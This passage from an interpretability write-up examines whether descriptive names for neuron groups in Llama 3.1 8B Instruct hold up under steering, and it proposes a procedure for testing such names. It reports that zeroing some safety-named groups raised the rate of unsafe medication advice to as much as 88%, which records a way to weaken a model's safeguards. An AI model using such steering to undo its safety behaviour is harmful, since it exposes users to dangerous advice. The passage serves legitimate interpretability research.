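The addition results for 18 + 24 show a clearer reversal. One group is named "first operand echo", which suggests that it makes the model repeat the 18. Zeroing this group raised the answer "18" to 24.4%, compared with around 7% for most other groups, and doubling it cut "18" to 0.3%. The group may respond to the first number, but it seems to help the model use that number in the sum rather than repeat it.

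### Safety names and unsafe answers

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about medication. They zeroed or doubled each of the 20 groups of neurons and generated 50 responses at each setting. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which responses were unsafe. Without steering, it judged 28% of responses unsafe.

Nine of the groups have names about safety, caution or refusal. If these names describe what the groups do, zeroing a group should raise the unsafe rate and doubling it should lower the rate.

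| Group | Unsafe when zeroed | Unsafe when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Cautious medication hedging | 54% | 26% |
| Cautious medical hedging | 48% | 46% |
| Advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% |
| Medical safety disclaimers | 44% | 36% |
| System-safety disclaimers | 34% | 40% |
| Medical advice refusal | 30% | 46% |
| Safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |

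Only the first two groups moved in the predicted direction both times. With 50 responses, a difference of less than about 18 points from the unsteered rate could easily be due to chance, so their small drops on doubling are not reliable evidence either.

Steering the feature labeled "Medication safety deflection" had the opposite effect from the one its label suggests. The rise to 38% could be chance, but the fall to 0% almost certainly isn't. The label would fit these results if it meant deflecting attention *from* safety, but a label that can fit opposite results isn't very useful.

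Across Arora and colleagues' variations of the prompt, there were fewer unsafe responses when this group contributed more (a correlation of −0.57). That correlation alone would have supported the usual reading of the group's name, but the group may just respond to wording that tends to appear in the safer versions of the prompt.

Another group is called "urgent medication reminders" in the table of results and "medical pronouns" in the text. Zeroing it gave 0% and doubling it gave 52%. Arora and colleagues note that it acts mainly at the final token before the response, and they think it is responsible for general instruction-following in this case. A reader would not guess this from either name. One could test the idea by zeroing the group on harmless requests that have nothing to do with medicine. If they are right, those responses should change too.

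They don't offer a similar reading of "medication safety deflection". It may have a comparable role, since zeroing either group left no unsafe or incoherent responses, but this is a guess.

The table also needs a comparison with random groups of neurons. Doubling raised the unsafe rate for 17 of the 20 groups, whatever their names, and zeroing raised it for 13. Disturbing this model may make it less safe on this prompt regardless of which neurons are changed. If so, some of the names that seem to pass the zeroing test do so only because of this general effect.

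### How to test a name

An annotator can avoid most of these problems by deciding what result would count against a name before steering. Good features to test this way are the 15 that probe prompting named "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph and "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph.

1. Write down the rival name. Here it is "say a capital".
2. Find a prompt on which the two names predict different results. A question about the capital of the state containing Chicago would work, because the answer is "Springfield".
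3. Write down both predictions, along with the result to expect if the features have no role in the answer.
4. Amplify the features, and do the same with random features from the same layers.
5. Repeat the test on other prompts without changing the strength. If finding a good strength takes a search, use separate prompts for the search.

| Name | "Austin" compared with "Springfield" | "Springfield" compared with "Chicago" |
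|---|---|---|
| Say Austin | "Austin" gains | Little change |
| Say a capital | Little change | "Springfield" gains |
| No role in the answer | Little change | Little change |

It is better to compare logits than probabilities, for the reason that the "Georgia" and "Atlanta" results illustrate. For the first comparison, the annotator would calculate

$$D = \Delta\ell_{\text{Austin}} - \Delta\ell_{\text{Springfield}}$$

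where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in an answer's logit. "Say Austin" predicts that $D$ is clearly positive, and "say a capital" predicts that it is close to zero. A gain for some third answer doesn't affect $D$.

The prompts should include some that the model gets wrong, because a label, like the circuits that Zhang and colleagues tested, can fit the model's successes without accounting for its errors.

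If the results fit neither name, the annotator should give the group a neutral name, such as its layer and token position, until somebody thinks of a better one to test.
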